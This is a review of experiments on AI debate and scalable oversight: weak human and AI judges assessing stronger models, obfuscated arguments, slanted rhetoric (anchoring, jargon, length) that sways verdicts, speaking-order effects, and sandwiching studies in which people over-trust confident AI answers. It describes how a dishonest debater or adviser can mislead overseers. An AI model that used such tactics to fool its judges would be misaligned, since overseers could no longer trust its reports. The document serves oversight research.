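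A judge who checks only a few steps of a long argument learns little about whether it is sound. In an invented example, an argument has 100 steps and is either entirely sound or has one flawed step. The judge thinks both equally likely and checks five steps at random. If the argument is sound, the judge will find nothing wrong, but if it is flawed, there is a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. A judge who finds no flaw should therefore be only 1/(1 + 0.95), or about 51%, confident that the argument is sound.

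Subject knowledge gives a debate judge a clear advantage in principle. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to explain why in steps a layperson could verify. They may judge from experience that a conclusion is wrong even if they can't find the faulty step. A physicist judging a physics debate could use that experience, whereas a novice would know only that one side suspects a mistake and the other doesn't. The advantage disappears on questions where no human has such experience, which are the questions people most want debate to work for.

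The team looked for ways to make debate fail, but did not measure how often it failed or compare physicists with laypeople. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments a significant problem in debates about stories. The judges in those debates could ask questions and see quotations from the text, so experiments with hidden text may make novices look safer as judges than they would be on physics questions.

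### Non-programmers and weaker chess players

In 2024 a group at New York University tried to measure the effect of missing skill directly. Five people who could not program looked at a short piece of code and an input, and chose which of two outputs the code would produce. In some sessions AI models debated the answer, and in others a single model acted as a consultant. The judges had practised judging in the story experiments of Khan and colleagues but had no knowledge of the subject. They could search the web but visited fewer than one site per session on average.

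The group ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped that version of the project. The models could not argue competently for wrong answers on easy questions, and on harder ones they made too many mistakes whichever side they argued. One model refused to help whenever the instructions hinted at misleading anyone. Judges did so well against a lone consultant that the experiment no longer resembled the situation it was meant to study, in which a system understands the subject far better than the judge and can exploit the difference.

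The scores were high because the advisers lied badly, as GPT-4 had about the stories. The scores are therefore not evidence that non-programmers can safely judge code.

Volunteers on the forum LessWrong tested chess skill instead in a series of "Deception Chess" games, in which weaker players took advice from stronger ones who might be lying. Chess suits this kind of study because ratings put all players on one scale. Researchers could give the same mixture of honest and dishonest advice to beginners, club players and masters, and see whose play suffered most. That would take many games at each level, and the LessWrong games were informal.

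### When the judge can see everything

Because there are too few suitable human experiments, researchers have used weaker AI models as stand-ins for unskilled judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debate nine sets of questions, with four models as judges. For three of the sets, only the debaters could see the article containing the evidence. For the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judges saw everything the debaters saw.

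With a hidden article, three of the four judges were more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone. The exception was Gemma 7B, the weakest. With nothing hidden in the text-only questions, most of the benefit disappeared:

- GPT-3.5 improved slightly (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable improvement (p = 0.1).
- Gemma 7B did worse than it had alone.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, also did worse.

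Debate still beat consultancy throughout, but that is an easy comparison to win, because the consultant was wrong half the time.

The likely reason is that a judge who cannot see the article lacks facts, and every genuine quotation supplies one. A judge with a mathematics problem already has all the facts, so debaters can only add reasoning, and a judge who could not have done that reasoning may be unable to check it. Another possible explanation, from Kenton and colleagues, is that developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to them. This explanation would not apply to human judges.

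When the lone consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen, judges were about as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. When a second model had to argue against that answer, judges were much better at noticing wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

### Checking a criticism or taking it on trust

The most recent of these experiments examines how a weak judge uses criticism. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, again used AI models as judges and hid nothing from them. A stronger model wrote an answer to a programming or logic problem and defended it. In the debates, another copy of that model acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree, and the judge then decided whether the answer was right. The consultancies had no critic.

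The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, in percentage points. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge solves alone | Gain from critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
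|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the top three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. Judges with a critic mainly improved by approving fewer wrong answers. In the bottom two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did its own checking less often when it had a critic. It tended to summarise the criticism as testimony, much as Goldman's novice has to rely on an expert's word. The two conditions, a critic better than the judge and a judge that verifies,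 failed together in both of these pairs, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The 14-point gain in code also shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, give an example of each outcome. In one problem, a program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) with *n* points whose branch sizes add up to a given total *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it again and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The program was wrong because it would accept this request, even though the total for three points must be at least 5.

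In the other example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for *n* = 0, though the program contained no such rule, and rejected the objection with high confidence. The judge had the information it needed, and its table looked like verification, but it had not gone back to the code.

Removing every speech after the critic's opening barely changed the results. However, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where researchers trained a model by debate, extra rounds helped more when the judge was weaker.

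The third column of the table is the most encouraging for novices. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of the logic problems alone but gained a great deal from a critic, because testing one specific objection is much easier than solving the whole problem. However, the three successful pairs were also the most capable overall, and Elasky and colleagues describe this as a threshold of ability, much like the one Irving and Askell had guessed at. With five pairs, the threshold is still a hypothesis, and it is about models rather than people. A person who can't program could probably learn to try *n* = 3 and *s* = 3 by hand, but the non-programmers in New York hardly used the search engine they had.

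## Non-experts judging debates on unfamiliar science

In most experiments with human judges so far, the debates were about short stories the judges had not read. In an experiment published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues instead used ten topics from science and technology, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers, supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. They recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. It is a far more capable debater than the GPT-4 models in the story experiments, though newer models have surpassed it.

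These debaters had no text to quote from. Nothing marked their facts as genuine, and participants were told not to look anything up. If one side said an aircraft had carried passengers and the other denied it, the judge had to decide whom to believe, much like Goldman's novice listening to two experts.

### A general belief and a specific question

Each participant first chose between two general statements about a topic, one true and one false. For supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that people have built aircraft that can fly at or above the speed of sound, and the false one was that nobody has built an aircraft that does so reliably. Carro and colleagues call judges who chose the true statement "grounded" and those who chose the false one "erroneous". They kept the two groups roughly equal in size, dropping responses at random from the larger one when necessary.

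Participants then chose between two statements on a narrower question and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. One question was about US policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, dates the ban to 1973. The false statement was that the government paid for research into such flights, then lost interest after concluding they were not viable. Participants next read a three-round debate or questioned a single consultant, and answered again.

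The researchers wrote each false specific statement to fit the false general one. In the debate on US policy, the debater defending the false statement argued that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist. The other debater cited Concorde, the British-French airliner that entered service in 1976. But before the debate, judges' general beliefs and specific answers were only loosely connected, with both right or both wrong about 67% of the time.

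This design probably made lying harder, because the debater with the false statement had to argue from the false general belief throughout. A debater free to choose their own lie could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only the reasons for US policy. Anyone who remembers Concorde could reject the general belief, but rejecting a false account of the policy takes some knowledge of the history.

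### What an opponent changed

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy did not raise it: accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The percentages in the paper imply these numbers of judges:

| Format and general belief | Judges | Right before | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
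| Debate, belief right | 47 | 29 | 2 | 6 | 33 |
| Debate, belief wrong | 45 | 9 | 2 | 13 | 20 |
| Consultancy, belief right | 48 | 29 | 11 | 10 | 28 |
| Consultancy, belief wrong | 32 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 11 |

Judges corrected wrong answers about equally often in the two formats, 35% of the time after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. But judges who started with the right answer abandoned it much less often after a debate (11%, 4 of 38) than after a consultancy (44%, 18 of 41), a difference too large to attribute to chance. The opponent therefore helped mainly by stopping novices from being talked out of right answers.

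Judges with a wrong general belief improved by 24 points in debates, and those with a right one by 9. Both groups corrected nearly the same share of their wrong answers (13 of 36 and 6 of 18), but the misinformed judges had twice as many to correct. Neither group's gain was statistically significant by itself.

A mistaken general belief therefore didn't seem to make these judges harder to correct. That may not hold for beliefs people care about, because Carro and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which people were likely to have weak opinions, such as whether exascale computers exist.

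### Ending near 58%

The 92 novices' final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't enough on its own to show that they did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Two other groups read debates in the same way before a discussion. Across all three groups, 58.6% of the 324 judges were right after the debate, with a margin of about 5 points. That is better than chance, but a developer who trained a model on such verdicts would reward the wrong answer about four times in ten.

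The 16-point rise also depended on an unusually low starting accuracy. The two groups that went on to a discussion were right 52.0% and 50.5% of the time before the debate, and gained 11 and 4 points respectively. Judges who began with a wrong general belief finished below 50% accuracy in every version of the experiment. Rahman and colleagues, who ran debates as well as consultancies on COVID-19 claims, recorded 70.1% accuracy after the debates, but their judges knew more at the start.

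The experiment is stronger evidence that debate helped novices on balance than that novices are reliable judges, because a judge can improve a great deal and still be too unreliable to oversee anything important.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different, undebated question on the same topic. For example, someone might read a debate about US flight policy and then answer a question about a crash. They were right 50.6% of the time on the question they answered before reading the debate and 58.4% on the new one. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over, since the final score was almost the same as for judges who answered the question they had read about.

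The evidence for this is weak. The new score was not significantly above chance, and the true difference between the two kinds of debate could be more than 13 points in either direction. The questions before and after were also different, so some of the rise could come from easier questions. If the benefit is real, it may be because one general fact answers many of the questions. A judge who learns that Concorde carried passengers can reject several false statements about supersonic flight without knowing anything else about the subject. An overseer checking an AI's research would rarely find errors that share such a simple cause.

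### Confidence before and after

If people without settled views make better judges, those who are least sure beforehand should gain most from a debate. The less confident judges did gain 3.8 to 4.6 percentage points more than the others, depending on where the researchers drew the line between low and high confidence, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Even a real difference of this size could arise because unsure judges were wrong more often at the start and so had more to correct.

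Confidence after the debate was more useful for telling which verdicts were right. Among judges who had read a debate on the question, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Of the verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75, 74.0% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased this to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts.

A developer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else, but a quarter of those confident verdicts would still be wrong. A similar filter worked much better in the story debates run by Khan and colleagues, perhaps because genuine quotations gave those judges better reasons to be confident. Confidence also doesn't reliably predict accuracy, since Liu and colleagues found no link between the two among people judging debates about detective mysteries.

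In consultancies, where judges heard a single adviser, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while their accuracy slipped. Judges who heard both sides in a debate were right more often than those in consultancies, but their confidence rose less, from 58 to 68. Asking novices how sure they feel after talking to one AI would therefore be a poor way to check whether it had misled them.

### Votes and discussion

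Carro and colleagues also examined whether several novices judge better than one. They simulated votes by sorting judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and working out what each group would have decided. A weighted version gave more weight to more confident judges. Other participants had real discussions, either in a text chat of three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator or in an exchange with two AI models that each argued for one of the statements.

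| Procedure | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The first two rows give the accuracy of the group's decision, and the other rows give the accuracy of individual judges. Both voting methods produced significant gains (p = 0.028 for each). The final scores are less impressive, because a majority vote was only about 4 points more accurate than the average judge who had read a debate. The weighted vote got two more of the 72 groups right.

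The averages also combine two kinds of group with very different results. After the debate, majority votes were right 83.3% of the time in groups where most members had started with a correct general belief, and 41.7% of the time in the others. This is to be expected, since voting makes a group more reliable only if its members are right more often than not. A developer who doesn't know the answer to a question won't know which kind of group is voting on it.

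Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Among participants who talked to each other, seven gave up a right answer and six corrected a wrong one, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among those who talked with the AI models, accuracy rose by 2.9 points, which could be chance, and confidence rose from 71 to 76. Talking to each other seems to have made novices more confident but not more accurate, so collecting their verdicts separately would be safer.

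### AI judges in the same debates

AI judges gained less than people did. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly on their own, so the researchers also instructed them to hold either a right or a wrong general belief. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as accurate after debate (50.8%) as before (52.3%), and its answers moved slightly further towards its assigned belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%. None of three small open models improved significantly under any of the methods for assigning beliefs.

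The suggested explanation is that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. This fits what Kenton and colleagues found when they hid an article from AI judges. If that explanation is right, people may have done better than the models here partly because they knew less.

When identical copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate in panels of three, a judge in the minority dropped a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time, though this difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% in panels that had to reach agreement. In panels of seven that mixed models and personas, judges in the minority dropped wrong answers more often (27.8%) than right ones (11.1%).

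### No experts among the judges

Nobody in the experiment judged as an expert. The "grounded" judges came closest, but they had only chosen the right general statement, and before the debate they answered 62% of the specific questions correctly. Comparing them with the "erroneous" judges shows the effect of a prior belief, not of training in a subject.

No expert checked the questions either, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. They took the true statements from sources such as NASA and wrote false ones to match. For bioprinting, they count as true the general statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". But ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, says that printing a working, human-sized organ has so far been impossible. A transplant scientist might well have picked the other statement and been counted among the judges with a wrong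 belief.

On most of the topics, a specialist would presumably have known the answer before the debate, but it is not known how often Claude Opus 4.5 could have talked them out of it. Novices gave up 11% of their right answers in debates and corrected 35% of their wrong ones. At those rates, a debate improves a judge's accuracy only if that accuracy starts below about 77%. An expert who started at 95% would drop to 87%, which is still far above the novices' 58%.

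Experts may well hold on to right answers more firmly than novices do. Two AI models that judged without an assigned belief show how much this can affect accuracy. Both were right about 85% of the time before the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up about 10% of its right answers, almost the same share as the human novices, and its accuracy fell to 79.0%, though that decline was not quite statistically significant. GPT-5.2 gave up about 1%, and its accuracy rose to 90.4%. Knowing how often human experts are right before a debate would therefore not be enough to predict whether they would gain or lose from it.

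## Detective mysteries argued with slanted rhetoric

Irving and Askell hoped that skill at judging debates would carry over from one subject to another. Liu and colleagues published an experiment in October 2026 that gives some evidence on this. They recruited people online to each read one AI debate about a detective mystery and decide which of two suspects was guilty. They kept 369 responses. They also asked the judges how much experience they had with debates and mysteries.

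The four mysteries were about a missing high-school quarterback, a stolen diamond necklace, a briefcase that disappeared on a train and a stolen school trophy. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the whole story and instructions not to invent facts. Each took three turns, first to describe the events, then to make a case, then to answer the other side. The judges saw only the debate. They earned $4.50, plus $0.50 if they picked the culprit.

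Each judge gave only one verdict, after the debate, so the experiment can't measure how often judges made harmful or beneficial updates. It can show how much presentation changes verdicts, and whether experienced judges resist it better than inexperienced ones who know just as little about the case.

### Four kinds of slant

Seventy-two judges read a debate with no deliberate slant. The other 297 read a debate in which one side used one of four kinds of slanted rhetoric. That side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others.

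| Slant | What the slanted side did | Shift towards that side | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built its later arguments around facts already stated in the opening | 9.2 points | 0.105 |
| Overlooked fallacies | Relied on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | 0.201 |
| Jargon | Used legal, forensic or technical terms to sound rigorous | 7.2 points | 0.201 |
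| Length | Used more words and detail than its argument needed | 11.1 points | 0.052 |

Across all four kinds, slanted rhetoric shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single kind had a significant effect, which is unsurprising with only 72 to 76 judges for each. There was also no sign that any kind worked better than another. The longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, which may account for some of the effect of length.

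The published percentages imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when slanted rhetoric favoured the true side and about 43% of the time when it favoured the false side. A developer who trained debaters on these verdicts would therefore reward slanted rhetoric whether the answer it supported was true or false.

Overall, judges were right 51.5% of the time. Their accuracy was almost the same with and without a slant, because the slant helped the true side about as often as the false one. These judges did no better than guessing even in the plain debates. Judges in the story experiments, who could rely on genuine quotations, did far better. The difference may also come from the material, since mystery writers deliberately give innocent characters suspicious traits.

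The 8.6 points may overstate the usual effect of slanted rhetoric because the researchers used only slants that had already worked on an AI model. They had six models judge every debate in advance and kept a slanted version only if it won over at least one model and drove none away. Training a debater to win might also select for effective rhetoric, but Liu and colleagues told their debaters to use it and did not test whether they would learn it through training.

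### Speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001). The gap was wider in the plain debates, 75% versus 32%.

Judges of plain debates chose the first speaker 71% of the time. Slanting the first speaker's case did not raise this share (67%), but slanting the second speaker's case raised the second speaker's share from 29% to 50%. These results suggest that slanted rhetoric mainly helped the second speaker, but this is uncertain because the plain debates had only 72 judges.

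Speaking order is also hard to separate from the stories themselves. The true side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the judges may just have had two easier cases and two harder ones. The table allows a rough check. Visitors to the website that published the mysteries read the full text and voted on who was guilty, and the third column gives the culprit's share of their votes for the two suspects in the debate. The last column covers the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

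| Story | True side spoke | Readers blaming the culprit | AI models right, plain debate | Human judges right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | First | 84% | 3 of 6 | 72% |
| Necklace | First | 53% | 2 of 6 | 66% |
| Briefcase | Second | 58% | 3 of 6 | 29% |
| Trophy | Second | 86% | 5 of 6 | 51% |

Each pair contains one mystery that readers found fairly easy and one they found hard. The AI models did better on the two stories in which the true side spoke second, while the human judges did much worse on them. Speaking order therefore probably affected people's verdicts, but four stories are too few to say by how much. Running every debate in both orders would measure the effect more reliably.

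### Experience gave no protection

Liu and colleagues compared judges by their self-rated experience judging debates, experience taking part in them, familiarity with detective stories and puzzles, and familiarity with the kind of bias used in the debate. Judges who rated themselves higher on any of the four were not more accurate, nor were they consistently less swayed by the slanted rhetoric.

The 86 people who were very familiar with mysteries were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who were unfamiliar with them (p = 0.048). This difference may well be due to chance. Four ratings and two outcomes, accuracy and siding with the slant, make at least eight tests. If experience had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one would reach the 5% level. It is safer to conclude that familiarity didn't help than that it did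 harm, though perhaps enthusiasts expect a twist and distrust the obvious suspect.

Judges' familiarity with identifying biases and rhetoric made no difference to how often they sided with the slanted debater (odds ratio 1.00, p = 0.946). However, this measure was loose, because judges rated their own familiarity, which many may have overstated, and did so after giving their verdicts.

Judges with moderate experience judging debates sided with the slanted rhetoric more often than judges with little or extensive experience. This resembles McGuire's prediction that moderately informed people change their minds most, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and it concerns judging experience rather than knowledge of the subject.

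Self-ratings may also miss real differences in skill. The four stories came from a collection of 191 mysteries described in *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022). Readers solved 47% of the mysteries on average, compared with about 24% expected from guessing, but the ten best solvers solved 80% to 90%. Only first attempts counted, and nobody with average ability would solve that many by luck. Some people are clearly much better at mysteries than others, and Liu and colleagues did not test their judges for this skill. Solving a mystery from its full text is a different task, though, from judging two debaters who each select the facts.

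Self-reported familiarity also does not distinguish hobbyists from professionals. Someone who reads a crime novel every week and a detective with twenty years' service could both report being very familiar with mysteries. The questionnaire asked about professional roles, but the analysis of expertise does not compare judges by profession.

Judges' confidence was no better than their experience at predicting whether their verdicts were correct. Judges who gave one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to have sided with the slanted debater (p = 0.048). In the science debates run by Carro and colleagues, however, confidence did help identify correct verdicts.

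### Noticing the slant

Most judges could not tell when a debate was slanted. Of those who read a slanted debate, 55% reported noticing some bias, but so did 49% of those who read a plain one. Only 88 of the 297 judges of slanted debates (30%) named the right side, and 33 named the right kind of slant.

The 88 judges who correctly identified the slanted debater had picked that debater as the winner 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = 0.014). They may have noticed the slant and discounted it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid prompting people to look for it, so some judges may have called a debater biased because they had already decided against that debater. More careful readers might also be better at both spotting a slant and resisting it, without the first causing the second.

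Judges who spotted the slanted side resisted it somewhat, but they were no more accurate than the others (52% against 51%). The slanted side was telling the truth in about half of the debates, so rejecting it lost about as many correct verdicts as it gained. Warning judges to distrust polished arguments could also fail to improve their accuracy, unless dishonest debaters use more polish than honest ones.

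### Heel marks in a carpet

Judges who gave physical evidence as the main reason for their verdict were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% (86 of 186) for those who gave another, such as motive, opportunity or suspicious behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges' attention to certain kinds of evidence might help.

Nearly all the difference comes from one story. In the necklace mystery, a guest called Fiona is the thief, and her pointed heels leave marks in the bedroom carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets. Judges who cited physical evidence in this case were right 85% of the time (29 of 34), while the rest were right only 25% of the time (4 of 16). Many of the others based their answer on the pockets, where the colonel could have hidden the necklace.

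The pattern reversed in the quarterback story. Judges who cited physical evidence were right 63% of the time (12 of 19), compared with 76% (31 of 41) for those who didn't. Only three judges cited physical evidence in the other two stories combined.

The link between citing physical evidence and reaching the right verdict is also partly circular in the necklace case. The heel marks point to Fiona, who is guilty, so a judge who gives them as the reason for a verdict has almost certainly chosen correctly. If the writer had made the colonel the thief and the marks a false trail, judges who relied on the marks would have been wrong. To find out whether attention to physical evidence improves judgement, researchers would have to tell some judges to look for it and compare them with judges who weren't told to.

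Physical evidence did not protect judges from the slant either. In slanted debates, 69% of the judges who cited it sided with the slanted debater, compared with 62% of all the judges who explained their verdicts. All nine judges who pointed to a contradiction in the case were right, but they all had the quarterback story, which had the highest accuracy of the four.

### Professionals, anchors and jargon

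Research outside AI debate has compared lay people with professionals on two of the same weaknesses. One is anchoring, in which seeing a number sways a later decision. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 studies of decisions on figures such as damages or prison terms, with 8,549 participants in total. In studies that compared people who saw a number with people who didn't, seeing it moved lay people's decisions by 0.64 standard deviations and legal professionals' by 0.49. In studies that compared a high number with a low one, the effects were 0.94 and 0.84. Neither difference between the groups was significant, so legal training seems to help a little at most. However, a number in a case file is a much simpler anchor than a speech built around its opening facts.

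Professional knowledge protected people better against jargon. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues asked 430 people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones only restated it. Half of each kind also contained an irrelevant sentence about the brain. Participants reported their level of education, from no high-school diploma to a university post in neuroscience or a related field, which is a more reliable measure than how familiar they feel with a subject.

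The irrelevant sentence raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise (p < 0.001). Those with the most expertise rated bad explanations lower when it was included. In an earlier experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, which the study set out to replicate, experts rated good explanations lower when they included an irrelevant sentence. Lowering a rating for this reason is a fair criticism of the writing, but in a debate it could count against a debater who was right.

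The experts could recognise the brain sentences as irrelevant because they came from the experts' own field. A neuroscientist might be as easily impressed as anyone by forensic terms in a case about a necklace. Even within their field, the experts were better only at recognising irrelevant jargon. Väth and colleagues found no significant evidence that people with more expertise were better at telling good explanations from bad ones, and some academics with several years' experience gave high ratings to explanations that explained nothing.

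## People checking the answers of a more capable AI

Most people who use an AI system see one answer, perhaps with an explanation, and decide whether to accept it. No second system argues against the answer. In the experiments below, the AI generally defended an answer it had reached itself, and nobody instructed it to mislead.

### The first sandwiching experiment

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the first sandwiching experiment, in which non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do. A data-labelling company supplied ten people, five for each of two sets of questions. One set came from MMLU, a collection of high-school to professional-level exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The other was about short stories from the collection used in the debate experiments, with a five-minute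 limit that left no time to read a whole story.

Every question had four possible answers. The participants chatted freely with an AI assistant on 100 questions, then answered another 100 without it.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
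| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. But Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that the model stated confidently and that they lacked the knowledge to check. On the exam questions, participants' average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, which was higher than their accuracy. On the stories, where they could check the text, it rose from 38% to 75%, close to their accuracy.

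No experts took part, but one person in each group came close to being one. Without help, one scored 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the stories, well above the model. Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results because sandwiching needs participants who lack something the model can supply. The published figures therefore don't show whether the assistant helped or misled the two people who knew most.

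The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the assistant. Overseers won't usually have this advantage, though it seems to have made little difference here. Accuracy with the assistant improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

### Answering when sure and deferring otherwise

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts to find out how people had outperformed the model. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one (p = 0.013). They were most accurate when they sent no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

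This fits a simple strategy of answering the questions you know and accepting the AI's answers to the rest. The evidence is indirect, because hard questions probably lead to longer conversations as well as more mistakes. But the strategy could explain the whole gain on the exam questions. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as these people did alone. If they instead take the rest from a model that is right 57% of the time, they will score about 75%, as people did with the model's help.

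That calculation assumes that people can tell exactly which answers they know, and that the model does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the ones they can. Neither assumption is quite true, but someone could get roughly this score without judging any arguments.

The strategy can't explain the gain on the stories, because nobody knew the stories in advance. People checked the assistant's answers about them by asking it for quotations or searching the text for terms it had mentioned.

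An invented example shows why the strategy fails as AI improves. A person faces 100 questions with two possible answers each. They know 40 answers and would guess the other 60, so alone they would score about 70. With an AI's help, they answer the 40 themselves and accept the AI's answers to the rest.

| AI | AI right on the 40 | AI right on the 60 | AI alone | Person with AI | AI mistakes corrected |
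|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 24 | 36 | 60 | 76 | 16 of 40 |
| Better | 36 | 48 | 84 | 88 | 4 of 16 |
| Strong | 40 | 55 | 95 | 95 | 0 of 5 |

With the mediocre AI, the person corrects 16 mistakes, and the pair scores higher than either could alone. The person has not examined any of the AI's answers to the 60 questions they couldn't answer, even though the result looks like oversight. With the strong AI, the pair gets its best score, but the person corrects nothing. Real people are sometimes wrong about things they think they know. If this person were wrong about two of the 40, the pair would score 93, and the strong AI would score higher alone.

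An expert could use the same strategy and remain useful for longer. An expert who also knew 45 of the other 60 answers, including three that the strong AI gets wrong, would correct three of its five mistakes. But this advantage comes only from knowing answers the AI gets wrong, so it shrinks as the AI improves.

### Questioning an AI without knowing the subject

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few laypeople could answer, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language). Each question had two possible answers. The AI was right on 75% of the questions when asked directly, so someone who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%. Participants knew that it was usually right but not always.

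In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions alone and then again after chatting with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, according to a longer version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). This was still below the AI's 75% (p = 0.007), so they would have done better to accept all of its answers.

The AI's original answer was wrong in 192 of the 768 cases, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of those. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have failed to accept a right answer about 100 times. Doubting the AI's answers therefore made them less accurate overall.

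Conversations still raised their confidence in the AI's answer more when the answer was right than when it was wrong. With the average changes, someone who began at 50% confidence would end at 82% if the answer was right and 69% if it was wrong.

The person reported already knowing the answer in only one of the 72 cases. In 20 cases, the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the person got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the right answer by asking about it in different ways, or both. Skilful questioning can therefore partly make up for a lack of knowledge, but it worked for only about one in five of the AI's wrong answers.

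Half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. Reading them did not reliably improve overall accuracy (73% compared with 69%). It did make people more accurate when the AI's original answer was wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

General reasoning ability made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy correlated weakly with scores on a numeracy test (r = 0.25) and a logic test (r = 0.15), but neither score predicted accuracy once the analysis controlled for other factors.

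### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

People had much more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they rated their confidence in each possible answer, read GPT-4's answer, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using other AI tools, and rated their confidence again. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

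Recchia and colleagues found that people were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). After about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. The suggestions weren't very good. Specialists judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

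Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing the research, even when those answers were wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

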